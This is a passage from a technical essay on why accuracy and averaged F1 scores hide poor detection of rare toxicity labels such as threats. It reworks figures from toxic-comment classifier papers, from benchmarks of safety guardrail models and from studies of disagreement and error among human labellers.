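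The paper uses Jigsaw's 159,571 training comments and holds back a fifth for testing. In one test, four older kinds of classifier sort 31,915 comments into toxic and non-toxic. A comment counts as toxic if it has at least one of the six labels, as 3,245 do. The accuracies and error counts in the table are Mohammad's, and the baseline, precision and recall are calculated from them.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
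| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 94.37% | 1,715 | 81 | 95% | 47% |
| Logistic regression | 93.64% | 433 | 1,598 | 64% | 87% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93.16% | 418 | 1,765 | 62% | 87% |
| Always-no baseline | 89.83% | 3,245 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Random forest | 76.85% | 724 | 6,664 | 27% | 78% |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, has the highest accuracy but misses more than half of the toxic comments. Logistic regression finds 1,282 more of them and raises 1,517 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed toxic comment is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. About one comment in ten in this test is toxic, which makes it far less unbalanced than the threat label.

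The paper's recall column doesn't reveal the problem because it reports the weighted average of recall over the toxic and non-toxic classes, which always equals accuracy. XGBoost's recall and accuracy are both listed as 94.37%, and the two columns also match for the other three classifiers. For toxic comments alone, XGBoost's recall is 47%. The appendix does include the counts that show this, and its text states how many toxic comments XGBoost misses.

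The macro-F1 scores are also hard to trust. Macro-F1 over the toxic and non-toxic classes, calculated from the error counts, is 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for XGBoost. The main results table gives 0.789 and 0.835, which reverses the ranking. The appendix text gives two more values for logistic regression, 0.94 and 0.841.

### Eight threats out of 74

Another appendix table gives results for a model with five separate outputs, one for each label except severe toxic. Precision, recall and the number of comments with each label come from Mohammad, and the accuracies are calculated from them.

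| Label | Comments with the label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Always-no accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3,056 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 95.69% | 90.42% |
| Obscene | 1,715 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 97.67% | 94.63% |
| Insult | 1,614 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 97.07% | 94.94% |
| Identity hate | 294 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 99.15% | 99.08% |
| Threat | 74 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 99.75% | 99.77% |
| Mean | | 0.75 | 0.40 | 97.87% | 95.77% |

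For threats, a recall of 0.11 means that the model caught 8 of the 74. A precision of 0.38 means that it flagged about 21 comments as threats, 13 of them wrongly. The 66 misses and 13 false alarms add up to 79 errors. The same calculation for all five labels gives about 3,404 errors.

Calculating accuracy from the error counts requires the size of the test set, which this table doesn't include. The accuracies above assume 31,915 comments, because another table in the paper, for a two-class test, lists that total with the same 3,056 toxic comments. Five labels then make 159,575 decisions, and 3,404 errors give a mean accuracy of about 97.9%.

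The model is slightly less accurate on threats than the always-no baseline, which makes only 74 errors. This would hold for a test set of any size. Threat and identity hate have the highest accuracy but the lowest recall, so someone who read only the accuracy column would think they were the model's strongest labels.

Mohammad's figures appear to show the same contrast. In a table comparing a two-class model with the five-output model, one column lists an accuracy of 98.00% and macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.50. Those averages match the five-label results exactly, and the accuracy is close to the derived 97.9%. But the column is headed as the two-class model, so the two columns may be swapped.

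The split contains only 74 threats, whereas a stratified fifth of the training comments would contain about 96, so the split probably didn't balance this label. With so few threats, the model's recall on them is uncertain, but it is low throughout the interval of about 6% to 20% calculated in the section on F1.

### Where the 0.881 comes from

The paper's headline macro-F1 of 0.88 is the mean of two F1 scores in its final test report, 0.98 for non-toxic and 0.78 for toxic. Threats can hardly affect this figure, since most of them are also toxic and make up a small part of that class. The macro-F1 over the five labels is 0.50.

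The paper also lists CoGate-LSTM's F1 scores on all six labels, which range from 0.68 for threats to 0.88 for obscene, with a mean of 0.79. No average of these scores could be 0.881, because the highest is 0.88. But a reader could easily assume that a macro-F1 in a paper about rare labels is an average over those labels, especially since the abstract mentions their gains in the next sentence.

The tables also give different scores for the weakest label. The table of six labels gives a lowest F1 of 0.68, for threats. The overall comparison of models gives CoGate-LSTM a minimum F1 of 0.235, and the five-label report gives 0.17 for threats. The text describes the model in the five-label report as one of two CoGate-LSTM configurations, but then attributes its low scores to "a vanilla BiLSTM", a standard network without the paper's new component.

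If the five-label model is only a baseline, CoGate-LSTM may have an F1 of 0.68 on threats, which would be a good result. But that would not explain the 23.5% that the comparison table clearly assigns to CoGate-LSTM. The paper also reports the 0.68 without the precision, the recall or the number of threats. The only table that gives all three for threats shows the model catching 8 out of 74.

Mohammad gives a 95% interval of 0.873 to 0.889 for the headline macro-F1. The interval is narrow because the toxic class has over 3,000 test comments. An interval for F1 on 74 threats would be far wider, and readers would need it to judge the claim about rare labels.

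In one of the paper's experiments, two networks trained on text that had not been preprocessed appear to have reproduced the always-no baseline by accident. Both had an F1 of 0.00% and an exact-match accuracy of 90.00%, almost exactly the share of Jigsaw comments with no label. The paper attributes the fix to a weighted training loss, which makes errors on toxic comments count more. But one of the two failed networks already used that loss, so preprocessing seems to have made the difference.

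With preprocessing, the weighted loss raised BERT's F1 from 77.4% to 81.2% while lowering its exact-match accuracy from 95.7% to 95.5%. The paper correctly concludes that accuracy is misleading on unbalanced data, but its other tables still have problems.

### A test set with four or five threats

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, from August 2026, reports its metrics more carefully. It gives micro-F1 and macro-F1 side by side, explains how they differ, and notes that threat and identity hate barely affect micro-F1 on the Jigsaw data. The table shows some of its Jigsaw results, in percent. BERT and RoBERTa are language models trained on labelled Jigsaw comments, while LLaDA and BART-MNLI had no such training. The table includes LLaDA's results for three wordings of the question it was given.

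| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 73.6 | 40.4 |
| RoBERTa | 72.6 | 41.0 |
| LLaDA, "contains" | 45.1 | 28.5 |
| LLaDA, "classified as" | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| LLaDA, default wording | 37.9 | 20.5 |
| BART-MNLI, default wording | 33.3 | 27.2 |

BERT scores higher than RoBERTa on micro-F1, "contains" scores higher than "classified as", and the default LLaDA scores higher than BART-MNLI. All three rankings reverse on macro-F1. Because the paper reports both metrics, readers can see that which option scores higher depends on the metric.

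BERT's two scores also suggest that it found very few of the rare labels. Its macro-F1 of 40.4 is the average of six F1 scores, so they add up to about 242. Toxic, obscene and insult account for about 90% of all the labels, so their F1 scores are probably close to the micro-F1 of 73.6. Together they would contribute about 221, leaving an average of only about 7 for each of the three rare labels. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a moderator can learn little about threat detection from a micro-F1 of 73.6.

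The thresholds may be partly to blame. The paper tuned them on 200 labelled comments and kept whichever method gave the best micro-F1. A random sample of 200 of these comments would contain 0.6 threats on average and would have a 55% chance of containing none. If it contains none, every comment flagged as a threat is a false alarm, so tuning on micro-F1 can only favour thresholds that flag fewer threats.

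The test set is also small. According to the paper, it was limited to 1,500 comments because of the cost of renting a graphics processor, and only four or five of those can be expected to be threats. Suppose the set has five threats, and a classifier catches two of them with no false alarms. Its F1 for threats is 0.57. Catching one more would raise that to 0.75 and increase macro-F1 by 3 percentage points. The macro-F1 gap is 1.7 points between "contains" and "classified as" and 0.6 points between BERT and RoBERTa, so a single comment could reverse either gap.

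All the models classified the same 1,500 comments, which makes the comparisons fairer but doesn't increase the number of threats among those comments. The paper's macro-F1 is still the better guide to rare labels, but small differences in macro-F1 between models are not evidence that one handles those labels better than another.

### How common these problems are

These cases don't show how often toxicity papers hide poor results on rare labels. Opitz surveyed only overview papers, and those covered language tasks in general. The CoGate-LSTM preprint is a convenient example because it contains enough counts to check, but it may be unusually inconsistent. Papers with fewer tables might have better or worse results.

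Estimating how often papers report results for each label would require a random sample of papers that use the Jigsaw data. For each paper, a researcher would record whether it gives precision, recall and the number of test comments for every label, and what any "macro" score averages over. With 100 papers, the estimated share that report recall on threats would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

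## What experiments find when the same classifiers are scored several ways

When experiments score several classifiers on the same comments in several ways, the choice of metric usually changes how they rank. Sometimes the classifiers that change places are almost equally good, but in other cases one of them misses nearly every rare label.

### Thirteen models on the Wikipedia comments

Van Aken and colleagues compared 12 classifiers and an ensemble of them on the Jigsaw data. The models date from 2018 and are much weaker than current ones. The table shows five of the 13.

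| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.791 | 0.983 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.783 | 0.983 |
| Logistic regression on characters | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.776 | 0.975 |
| Convolutional network | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.748 | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.747 | 0.962 |

The same models rank best and worst on ROC AUC and macro-F1, but the order in between differs. The character-based logistic regression is twelfth of 13 on ROC AUC and tied for sixth on macro-F1. Its F1 for threats, 0.74, is the highest among the single models the paper lists; the others range from 0.67 to 0.73.

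These F1 scores depend on the thresholds, which van Aken and colleagues tuned to maximize each label's F1 on the whole training set.

An F1 of about 0.7 for threats may also overstate how well the classifiers detect them. The paper describes measuring "macro-precision and -recall for each class separately", so each label's score may be an average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Since F1 for "no" is almost 1 on threats, an average of 0.67 to 0.74 would mean an F1 of only 0.34 to 0.48 for "yes". A later paper, described below, averaged the scores for "yes" and "no", got 0.69 to 0.72 for similar models, and called its results comparable.

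Two models with similar scores can also catch different threats. The convolutional network (in a version with different word vectors) and the recurrent network had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.71 for threats, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.65, compared with an average of 0.85 across the labels. This is why combining models helped most on the rarest classes.

Van Aken and colleagues also read 200 of the toxic comments that the ensemble missed and 200 of its false alarms, and disputed many of the labels. Half of the missed comments contained no common swear word, while 60% of the false alarms contained swearing. None of the four metrics in the table would have shown this pattern.

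### Sixteen models on Civil Comments

In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) compared 16 models on six labels, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The table shows six of them, with their rank among the 16 in brackets where it matters. ResNet44 is an image-recognition network design that the researchers adapted to text.

| Model | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
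| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, focal loss | 0.982 (1st) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.46 (2nd) |
| RoBERTa, ordinary loss | 0.981 (3rd) | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.54 (4th) | 0.47 (1st) |
| RoBERTa, weighted loss | 0.981 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| XLNet | 0.980 (7th) | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.46 (16th) | 0.33 (16th) |
| ResNet44, trainable word vectors | 0.966 (13th) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.60 (1st) | 0.46 (3rd) |
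| ResNet44, fixed word vectors | 0.953 (15th) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 (2nd) | 0.42 (4th) |

The two ResNet44 models rank near the bottom on ROC AUC but have the two highest micro-F1 scores. XLNet has the highest recall and the lowest precision of all 16 models.

The three RoBERTa models differ only in their training loss. Their ROC AUCs are within 0.001 of each other, so they rank comments about equally well, but their macro-F1 ranges from 0.35 to 0.47. The weighted loss pushes scores up, so more comments pass the 0.5 threshold. A different threshold would probably recover much of the lost F1, so these F1 scores partly measure how well 0.5 suits each model.

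The training data also raised the models' scores. Duchêne and colleagues kept every labelled comment but only a tenth of the unlabelled ones. If a model's scores are calibrated to that sample, a comment scored at 50% has only about a 1 in 11 chance of carrying a label in the full data. By the cost formula given earlier, flagging it treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Some sites might want that weighting, but here it is a by-product of balancing the training set. The low precision shows up in the results because the test set was not rebalanced.

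The first RoBERTa model's recall of 0.88 is almost no evidence of how well it catches threats. The F1 calculated from the table's precision and recall exactly matches the micro-F1, so both must come from counts pooled across labels. Toxicity and insult account for 89% of the labels in the full dataset, and threats for 1.5%. If the test set has a similar mix, a model could miss every threat and still have a pooled recall of 98%.

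The main results table has no scores for individual labels. The only per-label finding in the text is that all the models had slightly more trouble with toxic comments and insults than with sexually explicit comments. Yet macro-F1 is lower than micro-F1 for every model, which suggests that the rarer labels have lower F1 scores on average. These results are compatible because a model may rank the comments with a rare label very well and still produce many false positives for each one it finds.

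The researchers dropped the severe toxicity label because a majority of raters chose it for only 13 of the two million comments.

### Training with 25 threats

In *A little goes a long way*, Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020) studied how well classifiers detect threats after training on very few examples. They drew small training sets from the Jigsaw data, each with 25 threats and 7,955 other comments, and tested on the contest's scored test set, which has 211 threats. They repeated each experiment 30 times and reported averages. For comparison, they trained on the full set of 478 threats. They classified a comment as a threat if the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

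| Classifier | Precision, 478 threats | Recall, 478 threats | Recall, 25 threats | ROC AUC, 25 threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on characters | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.973 |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.968 |
| Convolutional network | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.922 |
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.816 |

Even when trained on all 478 threats, three of the four classifiers found only about a third of the 211 threats in the test set. When trained on 25, the character-based logistic regression found about six of the 211, yet its ROC AUC was 0.973. It ranked most threats above most other comments but scored very few threats above 0.5.

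Juuti and colleagues then tried eight ways of turning the 25 threats into 500 training examples. The simplest was to copy each threat. Other methods inserted a sentence from an ordinary comment into each copy, replaced parts of words with similar ones, or used GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write new threats. The researchers also tried a mixture of the last three.

With the mixture, the character-based model's recall rose from 0.03 to 0.36, with a precision of 0.48, while its ROC AUC went from 0.973 to 0.972. The new version caught about twelve times as many threats, but someone comparing the two by ROC AUC would conclude that the extra examples had done nothing. That conclusion is partly right, since a lower threshold might have given the original model similar recall without new data. The paper reports no results with tuned thresholds to test this.

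Which version of BERT looks best depends on the metric. The precision, recall, macro-F1 and ROC AUC in the table come from the paper. The counts and accuracy are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded averages.

| BERT's training data | Threats caught, of 211 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
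| 25 threats | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.67% | 0.50 | 0.816 |
| With copies | 76 | 79 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 99.67% | 0.70 | 0.898 |
| With inserted sentences | 110 | 195 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 99.54% | 0.71 | 0.956 |
| With GPT-2's threats | 131 | 741 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 98.72% | 0.62 | 0.964 |
| With the mixture | 137 | 353 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 99.33% | 0.69 | 0.977 |

The version that flags nothing ties for the highest accuracy. Using copies gives the best precision, using inserted sentences gives the best macro-F1, and using the mixture gives the best recall and ROC AUC.

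The macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "threat" and "not a threat". Since F1 for "not a threat" rounds to 1.00 in every experiment, a macro-F1 of 0.70 means an F1 of about 0.4 for threats.

Copies and the mixture have nearly the same macro-F1, at 0.70 and 0.69, but the mixture catches 61 more threats and raises 274 more false alarms, or about 4.5 for each extra threat. The mixture is the better choice only for a site that considers a missed threat more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

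Juuti and colleagues repeated the experiment with identity hate, using 75 examples for training and 712 for testing. Without extra examples, the classifiers again had very low recall, from 0.06 to 0.12. For BERT, copies gave a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.50, while the mixture gave 0.27 and 0.62. This time macro-F1 was clearly higher with copies, at 0.75 against 0.68, but recall was still higher with the mixture. For each extra case of identity hate it caught, the mixture produced about ten more false alarms.

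### Guardrails that detect harm but misname it

In the benchmark by Mo and colleagues, Llama Guard 3-8B scored 70.0% on accuracy but 3.9% on category macro-F1, as noted in the section on F1.

Most of that gap probably comes from errors in naming the type of harm, since the model found many of the unsafe conversations. It got 30.0% of its safe-or-unsafe decisions wrong and had an F1 of 69.9% for unsafe conversations. Together, these figures imply that it correctly flagged about 35% of all the test conversations. Nearly 60% of the test conversations were unsafe, so its recall was about 60%. If it had also named the right category each time, its micro-F1 over the categories would have been far above the 13.8% it got.

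Llama Guard comes with its own list of harms, which differs from the benchmark's categories, such as "agent safety" and "mental health crisis". Training it on the benchmark's categories raised its accuracy only to 88.2% but its macro-F1 from 3.9% to 68.8%, so the low initial macro-F1 was mostly due to the mismatch in categories. In a similar example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma missed most of the harms in the BeaverTails dataset because its policy covers only four types.

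When Mo and colleagues tested trained models on conversations from two sources they had kept out of training, scores fell sharply. The models had already learned the 15 categories, so mismatched lists can't fully explain the drop.

| Trained model, tested on new sources | Accuracy | F1 for unsafe | Micro-F1 over categories | Macro-F1 over categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 84.8% | 66.1% | 46.4% | 28.9% |
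| ShieldGemma-9B | 83.9% | 65.6% | 44.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 83.1% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.5% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 19.2% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest macro-F1 of these four on familiar sources, 70.5%, and the lowest on the new ones. Its accuracy is only 3.3 percentage points below Llama Guard's, but it finds much less harm. By the same calculation as before, it correctly flagged 5.4% of all the conversations, compared with 14.9% for Llama Guard.

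The table also puts limits on recall. ShieldGemma correctly flagged 15.4% of the conversations, so at least that many were unsafe. At most 24.0% were unsafe, because Qwen3Guard-8B's correct flags and errors total 24.0% and include every unsafe conversation. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall was therefore between 23% and 35%, and Llama Guard's was at least 62%. A model that labeled everything safe would have been between 76% and 85% accurate, about the same as the four classifiers.

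Part of the fall in macro-F1 may come from the test data, because the new sources may have few or no examples of some categories, such as agent safety. A category with no examples usually scores 0 however good the model is.

Both category scores cover only unsafe conversations, so they measure how well a model names a harm separately from how well it detects one, but they leave out false alarms on safe conversations. Suppose 100 unsafe conversations involve self-harm, and a model correctly labels 70 of them as self-harm. It also wrongly applies that label to 20 other unsafe conversations and 60 safe ones. Its F1 for self-harm is 0.74 on the unsafe conversations and 0.56 on all conversations.

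Small differences in macro-F1 are also unreliable here. Only 70 of the 10,647 unsafe conversations with a single category are about child abuse, and the test on familiar sources used at most a fifth of the data. In that test, RouteGuard-8B, the system Mo and colleagues propose, beats Qwen3Guard-8B by 0.45 percentage points. A 7-point drop in its F1 on one category would erase that lead.

### Recall for each category

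Few tests report recall for each kind of harm, but some from 2026 do. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compares three guardrails with human labels on 1,440 Arabic responses from language models, 120 in each of 12 categories. For each category, it reports accuracy, recall with a confidence interval, and the accuracy of labeling every response safe. The table shows the results for child sexual exploitation, where 33 of the 120 responses were unsafe. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

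| Guardrail | Unsafe responses caught, of 33 | False alarms, of 87 | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 29 | 31 | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13 | 9 | 39.4% | 75.8% |
| PolyGuard | 3 | 2 | 9.1% | 73.3% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 72.5% |

Qwen3Guard catches 29 of the 33 unsafe responses but has the lowest accuracy in the table. Slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, which puts its accuracy below that of calling every response safe. PolyGuard is more accurate even though it catches only three unsafe responses. Accuracy can therefore rank the guardrails misleadingly even in a category where more than a quarter of the examples are harmful.

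For sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4's accuracy was 73.3%, barely above the 72.5% that labeling every response safe would achieve. Its recall was 12.1%, while Qwen3Guard caught all 33 unsafe responses. Because there were only 33, the confidence interval for Llama Guard 4's recall is wide, from 5% to 27%.

Over all 12 categories, Qwen3Guard ranks first of the three guardrails on both accuracy (84.7%) and recall. Flagging a response when at least two of the guardrails flagged it gave an accuracy of only 67.8%, because the two weaker ones often outvoted Qwen3Guard.

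*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested Iris, a classifier that scores conversations in 14 harm categories. The researchers work for Reflection, which built Iris, and used the company's own benchmark and policy. On users' requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, had 88.5%. The researchers then set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests. At that limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Qwen3.8-27B caught 66.1%, despite having a lower F1 than DeepSeek.

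Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning models' scores, which tend to cluster near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold enough to remove false alarms therefore also removes many correct flags. F1 at the default threshold does not reflect this problem.

The results by category show where the 78.6% average is misleading. Iris caught only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, while the best rival caught 65.6%. Iris led in 11 of the 14 categories for requests and in all 14 for responses. A request counts as caught if the highest of its 14 scores passes the threshold, even if that score is for the wrong category. That is enough for a site that sends every flag to the same reviewers, but a site that sends threats to a separate team also needs the category to be right.

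*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) also reports recall by category, which is reasonably strong overall but has several clear drops, especially on a dataset from OpenAI. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports worst-label recall, the lowest recall on any label. The half-blind model from earlier sections would score 0. Worst-label recall is a useful single number for checking whether rare harmful labels are caught, although it needs to be reported with precision.

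### Precision outside the test set

Many of these tests contain far more harmful content than a site would normally see. About half of the conversations in Mo and colleagues' benchmark are unsafe. Precision falls as harmful content becomes rarer, so precision measured on such data is a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports enough detail to see this with one classifier on two datasets. The last row is calculated from the other three.

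| | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| False positive rate | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 59.9% |
| Share of prompts that are unsafe | about 44% | about 7% |

Recall is almost the same on both datasets. On ToxicChat, the classifier wrongly flags a much smaller share of safe prompts, but its precision is 19 percentage points lower because so few prompts are unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 16%.

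Balancing a test set can even change which model ranks first. Ovalle and colleagues scored models on public benchmarks after removing items whose labels conflicted with their policy. The best reasoning model had a slightly higher mean F1 than Iris. When they balanced the classes by repeating items from whichever class was smaller, Iris came first, although the models and the distinct items were the same.

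*ExpGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier catches 86.2% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of a site's prompts were harmful, about 47% of the flags would be correct, by the precision formula given earlier. This assumes that the site's safe prompts are as easy to recognise as those in the test. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false positive rates on a team's own data may differ from those they measured.

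Recall may also differ in ordinary use if the test set's harmful examples are unusual. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose their 1,440 responses so that about half had been flagged by at least one of the three guardrails. Otherwise, they would have had too few unsafe responses to measure recall. But this selection probably made harmful responses that all three guardrails miss rarer in the sample than in ordinary output, so the recall figures are likely too high.

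To measure recall on real traffic, researchers have to look for harm among posts that the system did not flag. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did this for a social network and found a precision of 0.837 on flagged posts but a recall of 0.222 on a random sample.

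## What re-labelling studies show about the labels used for scoring

Every metric so far compares a classifier's decisions with labels that people assigned, so a correct flag counts as a false alarm when the label is wrong. Van Aken and colleagues re-read random samples of 200 of their ensemble's 1,794 misses and 200 of its 1,581 false alarms on the toxic label, and checked them for wrong labels.

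They disputed 23% of the labels among the misses, judging that these comments were not toxic, often because the writer was quoting someone else's abuse or using a rude word to criticize themselves. They disputed 53% of the labels among the false alarms, and most of those comments contained strong hateful expressions or spam. If the same rates hold for all 3,375 errors, the raters were wrong in about 37% of them.

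These were the researchers' own judgements, and they presumably knew which comments the ensemble had missed and which it had wrongly flagged. They also audited only the toxic label in the comments, so the audit gives no error rate for threats. The closest they came to auditing a rare label was hate speech in their Twitter data, which about 6% of the tweets carry. They disputed the labels of only 9% of 55 misses and 10% of 58 false alarms for hate speech.

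The 53% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole dataset, because wrong labels are more common among a classifier's errors. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* on 50,000 images that other researchers had relabelled from scratch. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong.

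### One label where several apply

Labels can also be missing because annotators could choose only one per item. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten annotators give all applicable labels from 15 categories to 15,063 prompts and responses, though their table of dataset sizes adds up to only 10,000. They kept the 24,034 labels that a majority chose, about 1.6 per item.

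One of their examples is a request for help in exploiting minors for an illegal financial scheme. If its only label is "illegal activity", a classifier that also correctly flags child exploitation is scored as making a false positive, while one that predicts only "illegal activity" is scored as fully correct despite missing the child exploitation. Recall for child exploitation excludes the request because it lacks that label.

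SLDRO, an existing toxicity detector, did well on single labels, but on the new, full labels its mean average precision was 0.445, compared with 0.503 for LEPL-MLL, a competing detector.

This result is weak evidence, partly because LEPL-MLL is the researchers' own method and took label frequencies and co-occurrences from the fully labelled validation set. The comparison also seems to use accuracy for the single labels and average precision for the full ones, so the metric may have changed along with the labels. A mean over 15 categories doesn't show whether the conclusion changed for any rare one.

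Some of the new labels look doubtful too. A question about how to "cure" a gay brother is labelled as health misinformation and adult content, but not as hate. All 16 members of the annotation team were men from one country with some training in machine learning. Kou and colleagues think annotators' gender is unlikely to matter for this task, but there is some evidence that it matters for threats.

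### How often raters disagree

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The odds of calling a comment threatening were 1.16 times as high for men as for women, and 1.87 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants.

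All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments, partly because the scale had five points, so a split between "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" counted as a disagreement. The researchers had also deliberately included more of the comments that people were likely to argue about.

The disagreement over categories is more worrying for rare labels. When all five raters agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time. An exact match among five people is a strict test, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also low. The median group of raters scored 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So a dataset may be fairly reliable on whether a comment is toxic but much less reliable on whether it is a threat.

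A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If 40% of people would call a comment a threat, a panel of five has a 32% chance of producing a majority for "threat", and two separate panels would give the comment different labels about 43% of the time. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) re-annotated samples from three toxicity datasets and found similar texts with different labels. It also found that some Jigsaw comments had far more raters than others.

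Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from slips or from comments with more than one acceptable answer. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their differences, corrected slips and marked answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

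Some disagreement between annotators is real, though, and more careful labelling would not remove it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts on which annotators were split between "hate" and "offensive". Of the pairs who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their reason, so they had noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it counted as hate. Training on majority labels, on the spread of votes or on each annotator's labels separately did not restore accuracy on these posts.

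Contested comments also account for a disproportionate share of classifiers' errors. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found this in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled for sexism by three native speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and smaller models trained for the task had fairly close macro-F1 scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while the trained models missed implicit sexism.

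How scoring treats disagreement among annotators can change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in tweets that scored systems against both the majority label and the full spread of annotators' votes. The team that ranked first by majority label ranked between 14th and 16th by the spread of votes.

### What label errors do to a perfect detector

To see how wrong labels affect the scores, suppose 100,000 comments include 300 true threats. The raters miss 20% of the threats and wrongly mark 0.1% of the other comments, so they label 240 real threats and about 100 other comments as threats. A perfect detector flags exactly the 300 true threats. It has 240 true positives, 60 false positives and about 100 false negatives when scored against the raters' labels.

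The table compares this with a common label that 10,000 of the comments truly carry, again with a perfect detector.

| | Threats | Common label, same error rates | Common label, same number of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases the raters missed | 60 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Comments wrongly marked | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Measured precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
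| Measured recall | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Measured F1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Measured accuracy | 99.84% | 97.91% | 99.84% |

A perfect detector's measured precision equals the raters' recall, the share of true cases they labelled. If they miss 20%, measured precision is 0.80 however common the label is. The detector's measured recall equals the raters' precision, which does depend on how common the label is. If raters wrongly apply a label to 0.1% of the comments that don't warrant it, they add about 100 false threats to 240 real ones, but only 90 false cases to 8,000 real ones for the common label.

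The same number of mistakes, or the same rate of wrong marks, barely changes the scores of a common label, but a 20% miss rate does lower its precision.

Accuracy barely changes with any of this on the threat label, so it is useless for spotting bad labels. Kulatilleke and Samarakoon (2022), in *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior*, simulated the problem with credit-card fraud in mind, randomly flipping labels in sets of 10,000 synthetic cases and scoring an otherwise perfect model. If 1% of the labels flip, accuracy is 99% at any prevalence. By calculation, F1 would be about 0.99 when half the cases are positive, 0.66 when 1% are, and 0.17 when 0.1% are. The researchers still recommend F1 for such data, but found that no metric they tried distinguished well between models when positive cases were rarest.

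Wrong labels can also give a worse classifier the higher score. A classifier that copied the raters' labels exactly, including their mistakes, would have a precision and recall of 1 despite missing 60 threats, so it would score higher than the perfect detector.

If the raters' error rates are known, recall can be corrected for them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how medical researchers evaluate a test when the reference test is itself imperfect, and found seven such corrections. In the threat example, only 71% of the labelled threats are real, so a detector with few false alarms and a measured recall of 0.64 would have a true recall of about 0.64 / 0.71, or 0.90. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. If the detector found the 240 threats the raters found and missed the 60 they missed, its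 corrected recall would be 100%, but its true recall would be 80%.

### Is F1 on a rare label mostly noise?

If a perfect detector can only reach an F1 of 0.75, F1 on threats may mostly measure the raters' mistakes. That would weaken much of the evidence in earlier sections.

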